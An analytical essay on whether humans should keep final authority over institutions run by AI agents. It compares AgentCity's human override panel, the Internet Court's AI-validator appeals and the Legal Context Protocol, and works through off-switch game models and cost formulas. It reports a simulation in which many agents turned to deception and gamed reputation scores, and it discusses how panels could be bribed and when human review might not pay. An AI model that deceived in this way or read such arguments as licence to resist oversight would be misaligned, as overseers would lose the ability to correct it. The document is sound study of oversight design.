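# Whether final human authority over AI agent institutions is worth its costs

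## Institutions run by AI agents and who can overrule them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, taking actions such as buying goods, signing agreements or writing code. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, such as a traveller whose agent books a flight. Agents of different principals have begun to trade and share work, and several groups have designed arrangements in which agents write the rules for such dealings or decide who broke them. Such an agent institution is a standing body or procedure in which AI agents make, interpret or enforce rules that bind other agents and, through them, people.

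An AI agent institution makes rules, judges disputes and enforces the outcomes. Suppose a marketplace for agents requires sellers to deliver within an hour. A buyer's agent complains that a delivery came late, the seller's agent blames the buyer's server, and somebody has to decide which account is right. Enforcement then mostly means moving money out of escrow, where a neutral party or software holds it until the deal is done. Designers can give each of these tasks to AI agents, ordinary software or people. The systems below differ most in what happens when a party refuses to accept the first ruling.

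### Why agents with different owners need shared rules

A single company hardly needs an institution to govern its own agents. It can instruct them, read their logs and switch off the ones that misbehave, and an employee can resolve conflicts between them. The company has none of these powers over agents that belong to someone else. A buyer whose agent has paid for a dataset and received junk cannot search the seller's logs or order the seller's agent to return the money. A seller has the same problem with a buyer who takes the data and doesn't pay. Both would be better off under terms they had accepted beforehand, with a judge neither of them controls, but neither can impose such terms on the other. When agents belong to thousands of owners, there is also no single person who can see what they are all doing together.

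Reputation can partly substitute for rules, because an agent with a bad record loses business, but it may not be enough. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, cites a simulated economy of AI agents called La Serenissima, in which 31.4% of the agents turned to deception during crises, although nothing in the set-up explicitly rewarded it. The deceptive agents gathered wealth 234% faster than the honest ones. Ruan argues that gaming the reputation scores was profitable because no institution stood behind them. This is a single simulation, and the percentages will not carry over to real markets, but the incentive to game reputation scores is common.

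Agents can already pay each other through a protocol called x402, identify themselves through ERC-8004 and exchange messages through Google's A2A, but none of these standards covers contract disputes, according to the companies behind a proposed dispute standard (The Sociable, *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes*, 2026). The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private dispute resolution, similarly says that when two agents close a deal, there are typically no verifiable terms, no clear jurisdiction and no agreed path to a remedy (press release reproduced in Cejvan, *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*, 2026). Both groups are promoting a product, and both quote very large forecasts. The association cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that agents will handle more than $15 trillion of purchases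 between businesses by 2028, though the gap exists whether or not that projection proves correct.

### AgentCity: disputes end with a human panel

AgentCity, published in April 2026, is a design for an economy of AI agents. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers so that no single one can quietly alter it. Its rules are smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that carry out their terms automatically. The design separates powers so that agents make the rules, software executes them, and humans judge.

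Legislation starts with a proposal for dividing up a piece of work. The proposal needs at least five sponsors. The agents take a straw poll, debate for up to three rounds in random speaking order, and rank all the proposals. Each agent has one vote regardless of its wealth or record, and at least 60% must take part. The winner is the proposal that beats the most rivals in head-to-head comparisons. Software then checks it against a constitution, for instance to see that it stays within budget, and a clerk agent turns it into a smart contract by filling in a template. Other agents bid for the tasks the contract creates.

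Agents can make laws to govern the work, but they cannot change the contracts that humans write. Some of these contracts determine who may take part and what the economy is for, and others set the procedures for legislating, executing and judging.

The Override Panel, a body of human adjudicators, sits above all this. Cases reach it in three ways. A monitoring module freezes an agent whose behaviour departs too far from its usual pattern and refers the case to the panel. A statistical test flags agents whose rankings are so similar that they are probably voting as a bloc. Human reviewers can also find problems in the logs. The panel can freeze or unfreeze operations, order sanctions and amend the constitution, and its members can block the release of finished work. Sanctions fall on the agent's human principal, who may lose a deposit or have the agent frozen. The designers maintain that no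 outsider can override a contract the agents have deployed, so the panel instead acts on the agents, their output and the constitution that later contracts must satisfy.

Since everything leads up to the panel, the design contains rules to keep it honest:

- The quorum is at least 2*f* + 1 members, where *f* is the number of bad or failing members the panel should be able to withstand. With *f* set at two the minimum is five, and the designers recommend seven.
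- No adjudicator may be the sole approver of more than two decisions of the same type in a row.
- Nobody may sit on a case if their registered address is associated with a participating agent. This catches registered ties and will miss a friendship or an undisclosed payment.
- Two thirds of the panel, rounded up, can punish a member by taking the deposit that each adjudicator must post.

The deposits are also meant to make bribery too expensive. If a project is worth *V* and the panel has *q* members, each member posts *V*/*q*, and the designers estimate that a briber must compensate two thirds of the panel for deposits they might lose. That means four deposits for a panel of five, or 80% of *V*, and five for a panel of seven, or about 71%. They conclude that bribery would be irrational, but this follows only if a corrupt ruling is worth less to the briber than those sums. A briber who could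 take all of *V* would still make a profit.

One of the design's worked examples indicates how much human attention it expects. In an economy with 100 projects a month, each worth $10,000 and split into eight tasks, humans review ten contested outputs, or one task in eighty, at $12.50 each. These figures are assumptions chosen to balance a budget, but they suggest how little of the work humans would review and how little time they could spend on each output.

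The design depends on enough adjudicators being competent and acting in good faith, an assumption the designers state openly. If they are not, the panel's review becomes a formality. If the panel is corrupt and most of the agents are hostile, the agents pass harmful contracts, the software enforces them, and the design has no other way to stop them.

The planned experiment to test AgentCity has no human judges. It will run 200 agents for 200 rounds under four arrangements, ranging from no rules to the complete system, with ten runs of each. Only the complete system includes adjudication, and in it a fixed set of decision rules replaces the human panel. Halfway through, the experimenters will remove 20 well-regarded agents and add 15 hostile ones, five of which vote as a bloc. One hypothesis is that the panel will act within two legislative rounds of an alert and at least halve the bloc's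 influence. The designers concede that their substitute will be more consistent than real people. Success would show that a rule-following panel can stop a crude voting bloc, but it would leave open whether five busy humans at $12.50 a case would do the same. The design was published while the main runs were still in progress, when the designers had only small pilot studies on mock contracts.

### The Internet Court: appeals go to more AI

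On 10 July 2026 a consortium of 27 companies launched the Internet Court, an open standard for disputes between agents. The GenLayer Foundation leads it, and the crypto exchange OKX is a member. According to The Sociable, the standard links existing protocols so that two agents can make a deal, put money in escrow and settle a disagreement in plain language with no human involved. The Sociable discloses that its report features a client of a related company.

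Heurist's *internetcourt* (2026) listed a set of instructions for agents in March, before the launch. Under these instructions, the parties write down a statement to be judged, guidelines for judging it and a definition of what counts as evidence. If they later agree on the outcome, the deal settles at once. If they disagree, each submits evidence and an AI jury finds for party A, finds for party B, or declares the matter undetermined.

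The jury runs on GenLayer, a blockchain network whose validators (the computers that check and approve each transaction) use a variety of AI models. *Optimistic Consensus Mechanism*, an older page of GenLayer's documentation, describes a standard panel of five randomly chosen validators, which developers can enlarge. A lead validator proposes a result. The others work through the case independently and submit encrypted votes, which keeps them from copying each other, and a majority is enough to accept the result.

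After a result is accepted, anyone, including people who had no part in the deal, can appeal it during what GenLayer calls a finality window. The appellant posts a bond, which they may lose if the appeal fails, and earns a reward if it succeeds. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, the number of validators doubles with each round until a majority forms or every validator has taken part. After that, or once the window closes without an appeal, the result is permanent and no person can reopen it from inside the system.

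GenLayer's documents describe appeals inconsistently. In the overview, a fresh and larger set of validators hears the appeal, while in the page on appeals, new validators join the original group and they review the case together. Under the second account, the validators whose ruling is being appealed help decide whether it stands. GenLayer justifies larger panels with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes that assumes voters make their mistakes independently.

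The available figures on speed and size are mostly company claims. GenLayer's *Building Trust Infrastructure for The AI Age* promises to resolve disputes "in seconds", compared with an average of 344 days in traditional courts. Unchained, a crypto podcast that interviewed GenLayer Labs chief executive Albert Castellana, gives a slower figure for cases that escalate, with up to 1,500 validators and a verdict in minutes. Both claims can be true if "seconds" refers to the first vote, but a party who wants a payment that can't be reversed must wait for the finality window to close. If the panel starts at five validators and doubles with each appeal, it reaches 1,280 after eight appeals, and a ninth would use up a pool of 1,500.

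There is little sign of real cases so far. The version that Heurist listed ran on a test network, which uses play money, and the listing shows four installs. GenLayer has said it plans to go through two more test networks, Bradbury and then Clarke, and a final round of security audits before its main network launches. The Unchained episode still treats GenLayer as not yet live. The Sociable's launch report doesn't give a count of disputes decided. The consortium launched a standard in July, but the court behind it has yet to show a public record of rulings that anyone could use to judge its accuracy.

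Two agents that adopt the Internet Court could also end up before a human jury, depending on which service handles their dispute. The standard's dispute layer lists Kleros and UMA as well as GenLayer, and in Kleros a randomly selected panel of community jurors decides each case. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes how Lemon, a Latin American crypto exchange, uses Kleros for a portion of its customers' complaints about unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges.

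### The Legal Context Protocol: disputes can reach arbitrators and courts

The third approach sends agents' disputes to institutions that already exist. In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association and Integra Ledger, a company that builds legal infrastructure for AI agents, launched the Legal Context Protocol, with Google, IBM, Circle and Wayfair among the founding contributors. It attaches legal information to a transaction between agents, so that each side can find and verify the terms, the consent given and the agreed method of resolving disputes. Payment protocols already record what one agent paid another, and this one adds "under what terms, governed by what law, and with what recourse", according to the announcement that Cejvan reproduces. Anyone with a web server can use it, and it doesn't require a blockchain.

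The protocol is a record and has no judges of its own, so who settles a dispute depends on the terms the parties attach. If they choose arbitration, they agree in advance to accept a private judge's ruling, which a court can usually enforce. If they choose nothing, the dispute may still go to an ordinary court. Riley Hughes, who heads the digital identity company Trinsic, warns in the same announcement that courts will apply their existing doctrines rather than wait for the industry. The announcement does not rule out terms that name a panel of AI models instead. The association's president, Bridget McCormack, wants its century of experience with commercial disputes "delivered at machine speed", but she does not specify how much of that work people would do.

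Engineers have also begun to draft protocols for handling agents' disputes. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, publishes proposals as Internet-Drafts, which count only as work in progress and lapse after six months unless renewed or replaced. The Agentic Dispute Protocol, in IETF (2025), takes human frameworks, including the United Nations' model law on conciliation, as its point of reference, and was due to expire on 17 April 2026. A separate draft, ADRP, by Stone (2026), was due to expire on 27 October. It belongs to a family of specifications that define the transaction in dispute, a tamper-evident trail of evidence, a "trust passport" for each agent, and escrow accounts that act on instructions from the dispute process. A human arbitrator could use the evidence and escrow accounts as easily as a panel of AI models could. The drafts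 are early attempts to build connections that might let an agent's dispute reach a human.

### The question

Final authority, or the last word, is the power to make a decision that nobody else within the system can overturn. AgentCity gives it to a human panel, GenLayer to its validators, and the Legal Context Protocol to whoever the parties name in their terms. Giving humans the last word may cause delay and inconsistent rulings, and let parties pick whichever forum suits them. It may also correct errors, make decisions more legitimate, make someone answerable for them, and provide a way to fix rules that have drifted from what people wanted. Whether these benefits outweigh the drawbacks may depend on the kind of decision, so the question is also when the last word should belong to the agents' principals, to courts, or to no human.

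## What it means to have the last word

Final authority is the power to make a decision that nobody else within the system can overturn. "Within the system" means under the procedures that the institution's own rules recognise, so the definition doesn't cover what people might do outside them. Final authority always applies to a particular kind of decision. One body may have the last word on who pays for a late delivery, and another on who may trade in the market at all. A ruling is not final while someone can still appeal it.

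### Powers that fall short of it

Suppose a panel of AI models in an agent marketplace rules that a seller delivered late and orders a full refund from escrow. A human might have any of several powers over that ruling. The table gives the usual terms of each power, though a designer could choose others.

| Power | Who starts it | What it can change | By when | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
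| Final authority over the ruling | The human or a party, as the rules provide | Can replace the ruling, for instance with a half refund | Before the ruling becomes final | The ruling stands, or waits for approval |
| Veto | The human | Stops the refund and orders nothing else | Before the money moves | The refund goes ahead |
| Appeal | Usually the losing party | The reviewer may uphold, cancel or replace the ruling | Before the appeal period ends | The refund waits or goes ahead, as the rules provide |
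| Amending the rules | Whoever the constitution names | Later cases only | At any time | The old rule continues |
| Switching the system off | The operator | Everything pending, but no refund already paid | At any time | The system keeps running |
| Consultation | The AI panel, by asking | Nothing directly | Before the ruling | The panel rules without advice |

A human who can only veto the refund cannot order half of it, even if half is the right answer. If nobody can lift the veto, the human has the last word on whether the refund is paid, but the AI panel still chooses which outcome to propose. An appeal gives humans the last word only if the last reviewer is human. The power to change the rule, for example by extending the delivery limit from one hour to two, helps later sellers but does not repay this one. Consultation is the weakest of these powers. In *Governance of Delegated Authority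 Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu say that advice influences a decision, but only an action that commits resources or changes something exercises authority.

The human panel in *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) has a mix of these powers, though it may not initiate legislation or carry out work. It can therefore stop a bad project and punish the owners of the agents behind it, but it cannot write the contract that the agents should have passed.

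The last column of the table may matter most, since people respond more slowly than agents act. In AgentCity, an automatic freeze halts suspect work even if no human responds. In the Internet Court, a ruling becomes permanent if nobody appeals in time. Bucci and Lu favour a default of refusing to act whenever a system cannot verify its authority, including during network outages. A marketplace following this rule would hold the refund until somebody approved it, which would protect the seller from a wrong ruling but make a deserving buyer wait.

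### Formal and real authority

The right to overrule a decision is of little use to someone who knows too little about it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*. In their model, a principal has a human subordinate, the agent, who looks for projects on her behalf. The agent has probability *e* of learning what the possible projects are worth, and the principal has probability *E* of learning this herself. Her favourite project would earn her *B*. The agent's favourite would earn her α*B* on average, where α, between zero and one, measures how far their interests agree.

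If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, she accepts his proposal, since it is worth something to her on average and a blind choice could be disastrous. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is what it costs her to become informed.

Suppose a project is worth $100 to the principal (*B*) and the agent's preference matches hers 70% of the time (α). She is informed 10% of the time (*E*) and the agent 90% (*e*), so she makes the choice in 10% of cases and the agent effectively makes it in 81%. Her right to overrule the agent matters only when both are informed and they disagree. With both sides' efforts held fixed, that right is worth *E* × *e* × (1 − α) × *B*, or $2.70 a project. If she were informed half the time, it would be worth $13.50. A reviewer who approves everything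 may be acting sensibly given how little she knows, but the agent then has most of the real authority.

Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that shift control towards the subordinate even though the principal keeps her formal authority. She may have too many decisions to oversee, too little time for each, or a need for other superiors' agreement before intervening. All of these seem likely when a few people oversee a fast market of AI agents. However, the model leaves out that in a dispute, a party who has just lost money has a reason to find the evidence and bring it to the reviewer. An appeal can therefore inform a human who could never have monitored every case, though it does much less for people who were harmed without knowing it.

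Somebody also has to decide which cases the human sees. *When Execution Is No Longer Human* (Dong, 2026) calls control over an AI agent's instructions, tools, memory and escalation thresholds "architectural power". Suppose an engineer sets the marketplace to send only disputes above $10,000 to a human judge. The judge may have complete authority over those disputes, but the engineer has given an AI panel the last word on the rest.

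### Why review has to stop somewhere

Any reviewer can make a mistake, so there is always a reason to ask for another review. If every decision could be reviewed again, no dispute would end, so some decision has to be final even if it is wrong.

Justice Robert Jackson discussed this problem in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Allen* (1953), a case about how far federal courts should re-examine state criminal convictions. One of his examples was a prisoner named Adamson, whom California sentenced to death in 1944. The state's highest court and then the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction. A week before his 1948 execution date, Adamson began a new series of petitions in state and federal courts, and in 1949 he brought another to California's highest court. Jackson regarded the repeated petitions as harassment of the state.

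Jackson also doubted that more review meant better decisions. He observed that a court reviewing another court's rulings will reverse some of them, partly because judges see things differently. He expected that a court above the Supreme Court would reverse many of the Supreme Court's own reversals. He concluded that he and his fellow justices were "infallible only because we are final".

The same case is also a strong argument against stopping too early. Two of the other prisoners, both arrested at 17 and sentenced to death, had evidence that their county kept Black people off its juries. Their lawyers served the appeal papers one day late, so North Carolina's highest court refused to hear the appeal. The US Supreme Court would not consider the claim either. Justice Hugo Black pointed out in dissent that no appellate court had ever ruled on it. Cases need deadlines to end, but a deadline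 can leave a serious error in place for reasons unrelated to the merits.

The last judge's decision can be wrong, though Jackson's remark is easy to misread as denying this. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the point with the example of a scorer in a game. As *Final But Not Infallible* (1998) recounts, nobody in the game can challenge the scorer's ruling, but the scorer still has a duty to apply the scoring rule. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) describes a similar distinction by Ronald Dworkin, between an official whose decision no other official can reverse and one whom no standards bind. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a baseball umpire, whose call that a runner is safe at second base can be both final and mistaken.

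In *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality*, Kristan objects that distinguishing finality from infallibility leads to a contradiction, because it can then be legally correct to do what is not legally correct, as when a bailiff enforces a mistaken final judgment. Kristan tests three ways to resolve the contradiction and finds that none supports the distinction. The objection is serious for a theory of what law is, but the distinction is hard to do without for evaluating institutions. If a final ruling were correct by definition, nobody could ask whether a human or an AI panel makes more mistakes when it has the last word.

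AI validators and human panels are equally fallible when they have the last word in an agent institution. Putting a human last does not solve the problem of who checks the final checker, so the argument for doing so has to rest on something else, such as the human catching errors that the AI models share or being someone people can hold responsible.

A final ruling can also leave the rule open to change. Jackson distinguished a judgment's effect on the parties, who normally remain bound even if new facts emerge, from its effect as a precedent. *The Claim of Judicial Finality* argues that, for more than two centuries, the Supreme Court's constitutional decisions have often not been final, despite what the justices and many scholars say. A seller might likewise lose a refund for good and still persuade the people who run the marketplace to change the delivery rule.

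### Three hard cases

A human may have the right to overrule any decision an AI panel makes, yet never learn of a particular ruling. If the right lasts indefinitely, the human keeps formal authority and the ruling remains provisional. If the right expires after a day, the ruling then becomes final, and the panel has had the last word even though the rules gave the human a chance to have it. Requiring the human's approval before any money moves would change this, because silence would then block the ruling instead of confirming it. Notifying the human would also help, if they had time to read the notice.

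Now suppose that no owner can change a ruling, but each can withdraw their own agent. An owner then has the last word on whether the agent continues to take part, but not on a refund it has already been ordered to pay. Bucci and Lu argue that automated systems have only the authority a principal has granted them. The refund can still be binding on this view, because the owner allowed the agent to accept binding terms and the other side relied on them. Withdrawing that permission mainly affects what the agent does next. Bucci and Lu note that even this can be uncertain, since an owner may revoke the permission while the agent is using it, and they want rules for whether actions already under way may finish. If all the owners withdrew their agents together, they could halt the institution, which amounts to switching it off, but the ruling against the losing seller would still stand.

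More commonly, a court can cancel a ruling for fraud but not for error. If the AI panel misread a timestamp, the court would have to leave the ruling alone, so the panel has final authority over whether the delivery was late. If the buyer had forged the timestamp, the court could cancel the ruling, so the court has final authority over whether there was fraud. Each has the last word on a different question. The court can also extend its authority by reading "fraud" broadly. Jackson complained of something similar in *Brown v. Allen*. Federal courts had once used the procedure in that case only to decide whether the convicting court had the legal power to act, but by 1953 lawyers believed the federal courts were considering much the same issues as on an ordinary appeal.

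### The Ethereum fork of 2016

Ethereum is a blockchain that runs smart contracts, and in 2016 one of those contracts, The DAO, held a large investment fund. On 17 June an attacker started to drain it. The contract had a function for splitting money off into a separate fund. Buterin (2016) explained that day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* that the attacker was calling this function repeatedly from inside itself. This let each transaction collect ether, Ethereum's currency, many times. The code allowed every step, but it also delayed withdrawals, which gave everyone else some time to respond.

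Fortune (2016) reported that no authority could simply return the money. Volunteers calling themselves Robin Hood tried to take it back through the contract and partly succeeded. Another proposal, a "soft fork", relied on miners, the operators whose computers added transactions to the blockchain. They would have blocked ether from leaving the fund. The Ethereum Foundation (2016), a non-profit that supports the network, stressed that this would stay within the protocol's rules and not reverse any completed transactions. The soft fork also needed only a majority of miners, who could lift the block later. In the terms used above, it was a veto, and it would have kept the money from the attacker without returning it to the investors.

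A "hard fork" went further by having people install new software that moved the ether. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote that no single entity, including the foundation, could make the decision. The developers used a public poll to set the default in Geth, a widely used Ethereum program, and that default applied to users who expressed no preference. The poll weighted votes by ether, so people with more of it had more say. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* gives the share in favour as 87%.

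On 20 July, 33 days after the attack began, the new software transferred about 12 million ether to a recovery contract, including both what the volunteers had secured and what the attacker had taken. Investors could then claim one ether for every 100 of their tokens. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that roughly 85% of miners were on the new version. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), the technical record, shows that the fork changed only the balances and left the protocol's rules the same, which is more exact than Fortune's description of the change as rewriting the ledger. The fork was therefore the opposite of an amendment, which changes a rule and leaves past outcomes alone.

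People who objected could keep running the old version, and some did. Their blockchain became Ethereum Classic, whose declaration of independence defends a ledger free from "third party interference". In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) announced that the foundation was putting its resources behind the new chain, though it did not oppose others using the code. The majority had reversed the theft for everyone who stayed with them, but it still stood on the old chain because they could not bind the people who left.

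Under the definition of final authority, the code had the last word within Ethereum's formal rules, but people acting outside those rules overrode it. So even when a system's procedures put "no humans" at the top, people can still overrule it when enough is at stake. The same probably applies to the Internet Court. People run the computers its validators work on, and if enough of those people installed software that moved a disputed payment, a rule that appeals end with AI models would not stop them.

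A large enough group can overthrow any institution, including a supreme court, but the fork was far easier than a revolution. It took about a month, used the network's ordinary way of installing software and left the objectors with a working blockchain. A designer should therefore expect people to consider a fork after a big enough loss. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* traces Ethereum's "social layer", the people who uphold and define the network's priorities, to this episode.

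The possibility of a fork is a poor substitute for an appeal. Nobody had a right to a fork, and no official had a duty to hear the investors or give reasons. *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, a developer's post from 2016, warned against setting a precedent that developers should make such choices. Later victims could not count on the same treatment either. The Defiant reported a poll about three years afterwards that asked how much stolen ether would justify another intervention, and 63% of almost 14,600 respondents said intervention was never acceptable. The question was hypothetical, and it involved undoing all activity since the theft, a more drastic step than the one in 2016. But the DAO theft had put about 13% of all ether at risk, by The Defiant's figure. A buyer who loses $40 because an AI panel ruled wrongly has no prospect of persuading thousands of strangers to change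 their software, so for that buyer no human has the last word.

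## When a human override improves a decision

An override is any human act that changes or cancels an agent institution's decision. It can correct an error or introduce one. Final human authority improves decisions overall only if the corrections do more good than the new errors do harm. That depends on how often the AI is wrong and on whether the human can tell when it is.

### The off-switch game

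*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the simplest argument for letting a human decide. A robot can take an action worth *U* to a human, where *U* may be positive or negative. The human knows *U*, but the robot can only estimate it. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for her. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth zero), or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

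If the robot decides alone, it should act when the action's average value, E[*U*], is positive and switch itself off otherwise. This yields max(E[*U*], 0), where E is the average over everything the robot considers possible. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action only when *U* is positive, which yields E[max(*U*, 0)]. Waiting is never worse, because max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and zero in every possible case, so its average is at least as large as both E[*U*] and zero.

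Suppose a purchasing agent is considering a bulk order with a 60% chance of being worth $100 to the agent's owner and a 40% chance of costing her $80. Ordering without asking her is worth $28 on average. If she knows whether the order is a good one and can stop it if it isn't, the average rises to $60. The $32 difference is the expected loss she prevents, 40% of $80. If the agent already knew what the order was worth, asking her would add nothing.

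The off switch in this game is a veto. In an agent institution, the designers usually decide whether a human reviews rulings, but they face the same comparison. Here, *U* is the value of enforcing a ruling rather than leaving things as they were.

### Reviewers who make mistakes and cost money

The theorem assumes a human who always judges correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and argue that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The car has a good idea of what it should do, and the toddler could not recognise a fault in its driving.

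Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the analysis to humans with any pattern of errors. Let *q* be the probability that a proposed action is good, *G* its average benefit when good and *H* its average harm when bad. If the human allows good actions with probability *a* and bad ones with probability *b*, waiting for her is worth

*qaG* − (1 − *q*)*bH*.

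Suppose the owner in the purchasing example judges correctly 90% of the time. Waiting for her is then worth $50.80, compared with $28 for ordering without asking, and she would need to be right only about 65% of the time to break even. Now suppose the agent improves until 95% of the orders it proposes are good. Ordering without asking is then worth $91, while waiting for the same owner is worth $85.10, because she blocks about twice as many good orders as bad ones. She would have to be right 96% of the time to match the agent acting alone. A useful reviewer can therefore become harmful as the agent improves, even if her own accuracy stays the same.

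Whether an override helps also depends on which decisions the human gets wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and who therefore does limited damage. Wängberg and colleagues also allow large errors. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) find the irrational human in that model odd, because she acts as if she were trying to make herself worse off. They instead model someone who has trouble distinguishing options of similar value. That is probably closer to how an attentive person fails, though an inattentive person can approve a disastrous action.

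The theorem also assumes that asking the human costs nothing. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the main result depends on this assumption. If a question costs *k*, including time spent waiting, the agent should ask only when the answer improves the expected outcome by more than *k*. When 95% of the orders are good, even a perfect human adds only $4 per order, so an owner whose attention costs $5 per question should let the agent act without asking.

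### When the AI and the human know different things

Garber and colleagues also drop the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. In their File Deletion example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains code that works on just one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth zero, and running it has these payoffs:

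| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human must decide without knowing what the code is. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so she agrees. The average over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking, since that code at worst fails harmlessly, and asks only about modern code, which can crash the computer. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. An assistant that always ran the code without asking would average 1/2. The pair therefore does best when the human decides some cases and the AI decides others, even though the human is perfectly rational.

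If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had, she could decide every case herself and average 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can decide alone at no loss. That side may be the human or the AI, and it doesn't need to know everything about the situation. The proof assumes that both want the same outcome, that review costs nothing, that there is a single decision, that the human is rational, and that both understand the structure of the game. When neither side knows everything relevant that the other knows, giving the human somewhat more information sometimes makes it best for the AI to defer to her less.

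Several of these assumptions fail in a dispute over a late delivery. The buyer's and seller's agents represent opposing interests, so neither can be trusted to share all its information. But the result is still a problem for a common form of human review, in which the reviewer receives only the file that the AI panel has already read. She has no information of her own, so under these assumptions her review adds nothing. To improve the decision, she would have to reason about the file better than the panel does. A reviewer who can call the buyer and ask what happened is much more likely to improve it, because she may learn something that isn't in the file.

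### A break-even calculation

A designer can put these considerations into one formula. Suppose an AI panel issues *N* rulings, a share *p* of which are wrong, and each wrong ruling does harm *L*. A human reviews them all at a cost of *r* each. She catches and corrects a share *c* of the wrong rulings, but she also overturns a share *f* of the right ones, doing harm *M* each time. The net gain from review is the harm she averts, minus the harm she causes, minus the cost of her time:

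*N* × [*pcL* − (1 − *p*)*fM* − *r*].

The figures in the following table are invented. There are 1,000 rulings, a wrong ruling costs $100, and a mistaken override costs $40. The reviewer catches 60% of wrong rulings, overturns 5% of right ones and costs $0.50 per ruling.

| Situation | Harm averted | Harm from mistaken overrides | Review cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of rulings are wrong | $3,000 | $1,900 | $500 | $600 |
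| 2% are wrong | $1,200 | $1,960 | $500 | −$1,260 |
| 2% are wrong, plus rare disasters, 60% caught | $4,200 | $1,960 | $500 | $1,740 |
| 2% are wrong, plus rare disasters, 20% caught | $2,200 | $1,960 | $500 | −$260 |
| 2% are wrong, only appealed rulings reviewed | $960 | $196 | $57 | $707 |

When 5% of rulings are wrong, the reviewer corrects 30 and overturns 47 or 48 that were right. Most of her overrides are mistakes, but review is still worthwhile because a wrong ruling left in place does more harm than a mistaken override. At a 2% error rate, she corrects only 12 rulings and overturns 49 that were right. With these numbers, review does more good than harm only when the error rate is above about 4%.

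The result depends heavily on the assumption that her mistakes cost less than the panel's. In a simple dispute over $100, wrongly taking the money from the seller may be as bad as wrongly taking it from the buyer. If a mistaken override also costs $100, the $600 gain in the first row becomes a loss of $2,250. The price of review also matters. At the $12.50 per review assumed for AgentCity, checking all 1,000 rulings would cost $12,500, more than the $5,000 of harm from all 50 wrong ones.

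Rare disasters can reverse the result. Suppose one ruling in 10,000 lets a hostile agent empty a shared account, at a cost of $50,000. That averages $5,000 of harm per 1,000 rulings, so a reviewer who stops 60% of such disasters averts another $3,000 and is worth having even when the panel rarely errs. But a disaster may look nothing like the errors she is used to, and if she stops only 20%, review loses money again. She may also cause disasters herself. If one in 1,000 of her mistaken overrides releases a hostile agent that the panel had rightly frozen, the expected cost is $2,450, which turns the $1,740 gain into a loss of $710. These rates are very hard to estimate from experience, because a record of 1,000 rulings has about a 90% chance of containing no such disaster.

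The last row shows a cheaper way to make review worthwhile, which is to review only the rulings that are appealed. Suppose losing parties appeal 80% of the wrong rulings and 10% of the right ones. The reviewer then sees 114 cases instead of 1,000, and 14% of them are wrong instead of 2%. She misses the errors that nobody appeals, but she has far fewer right rulings to overturn by mistake. This works only if appeals are a good sign of error, but parties with money at stake will also appeal rulings they know to be right.

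### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

It is hard to learn how often people correct a wrong decision in real cases and how often they spoil a right one. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) provides some of the best field evidence, from bail hearings in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk using facts such as past convictions and pending charges, then recommended release or detention before trial, and the judge could overrule it. The data cover 62 judges and 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020.

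The judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again. The researchers could therefore measure accuracy by the misconduct rate among the people each judge released.

A lenient judge's defendants may have a higher misconduct rate simply because she releases more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so nobody could observe whether they would have misbehaved. Within a shift, however, judges were assigned to cases almost at random and therefore faced similar defendants. This let the researchers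 use the results of judges who released nearly everyone to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion. The other 10% or so beat it on accuracy, and generally also reduced the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. Overall, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than a rule that released the same number of people at random, although that estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points.

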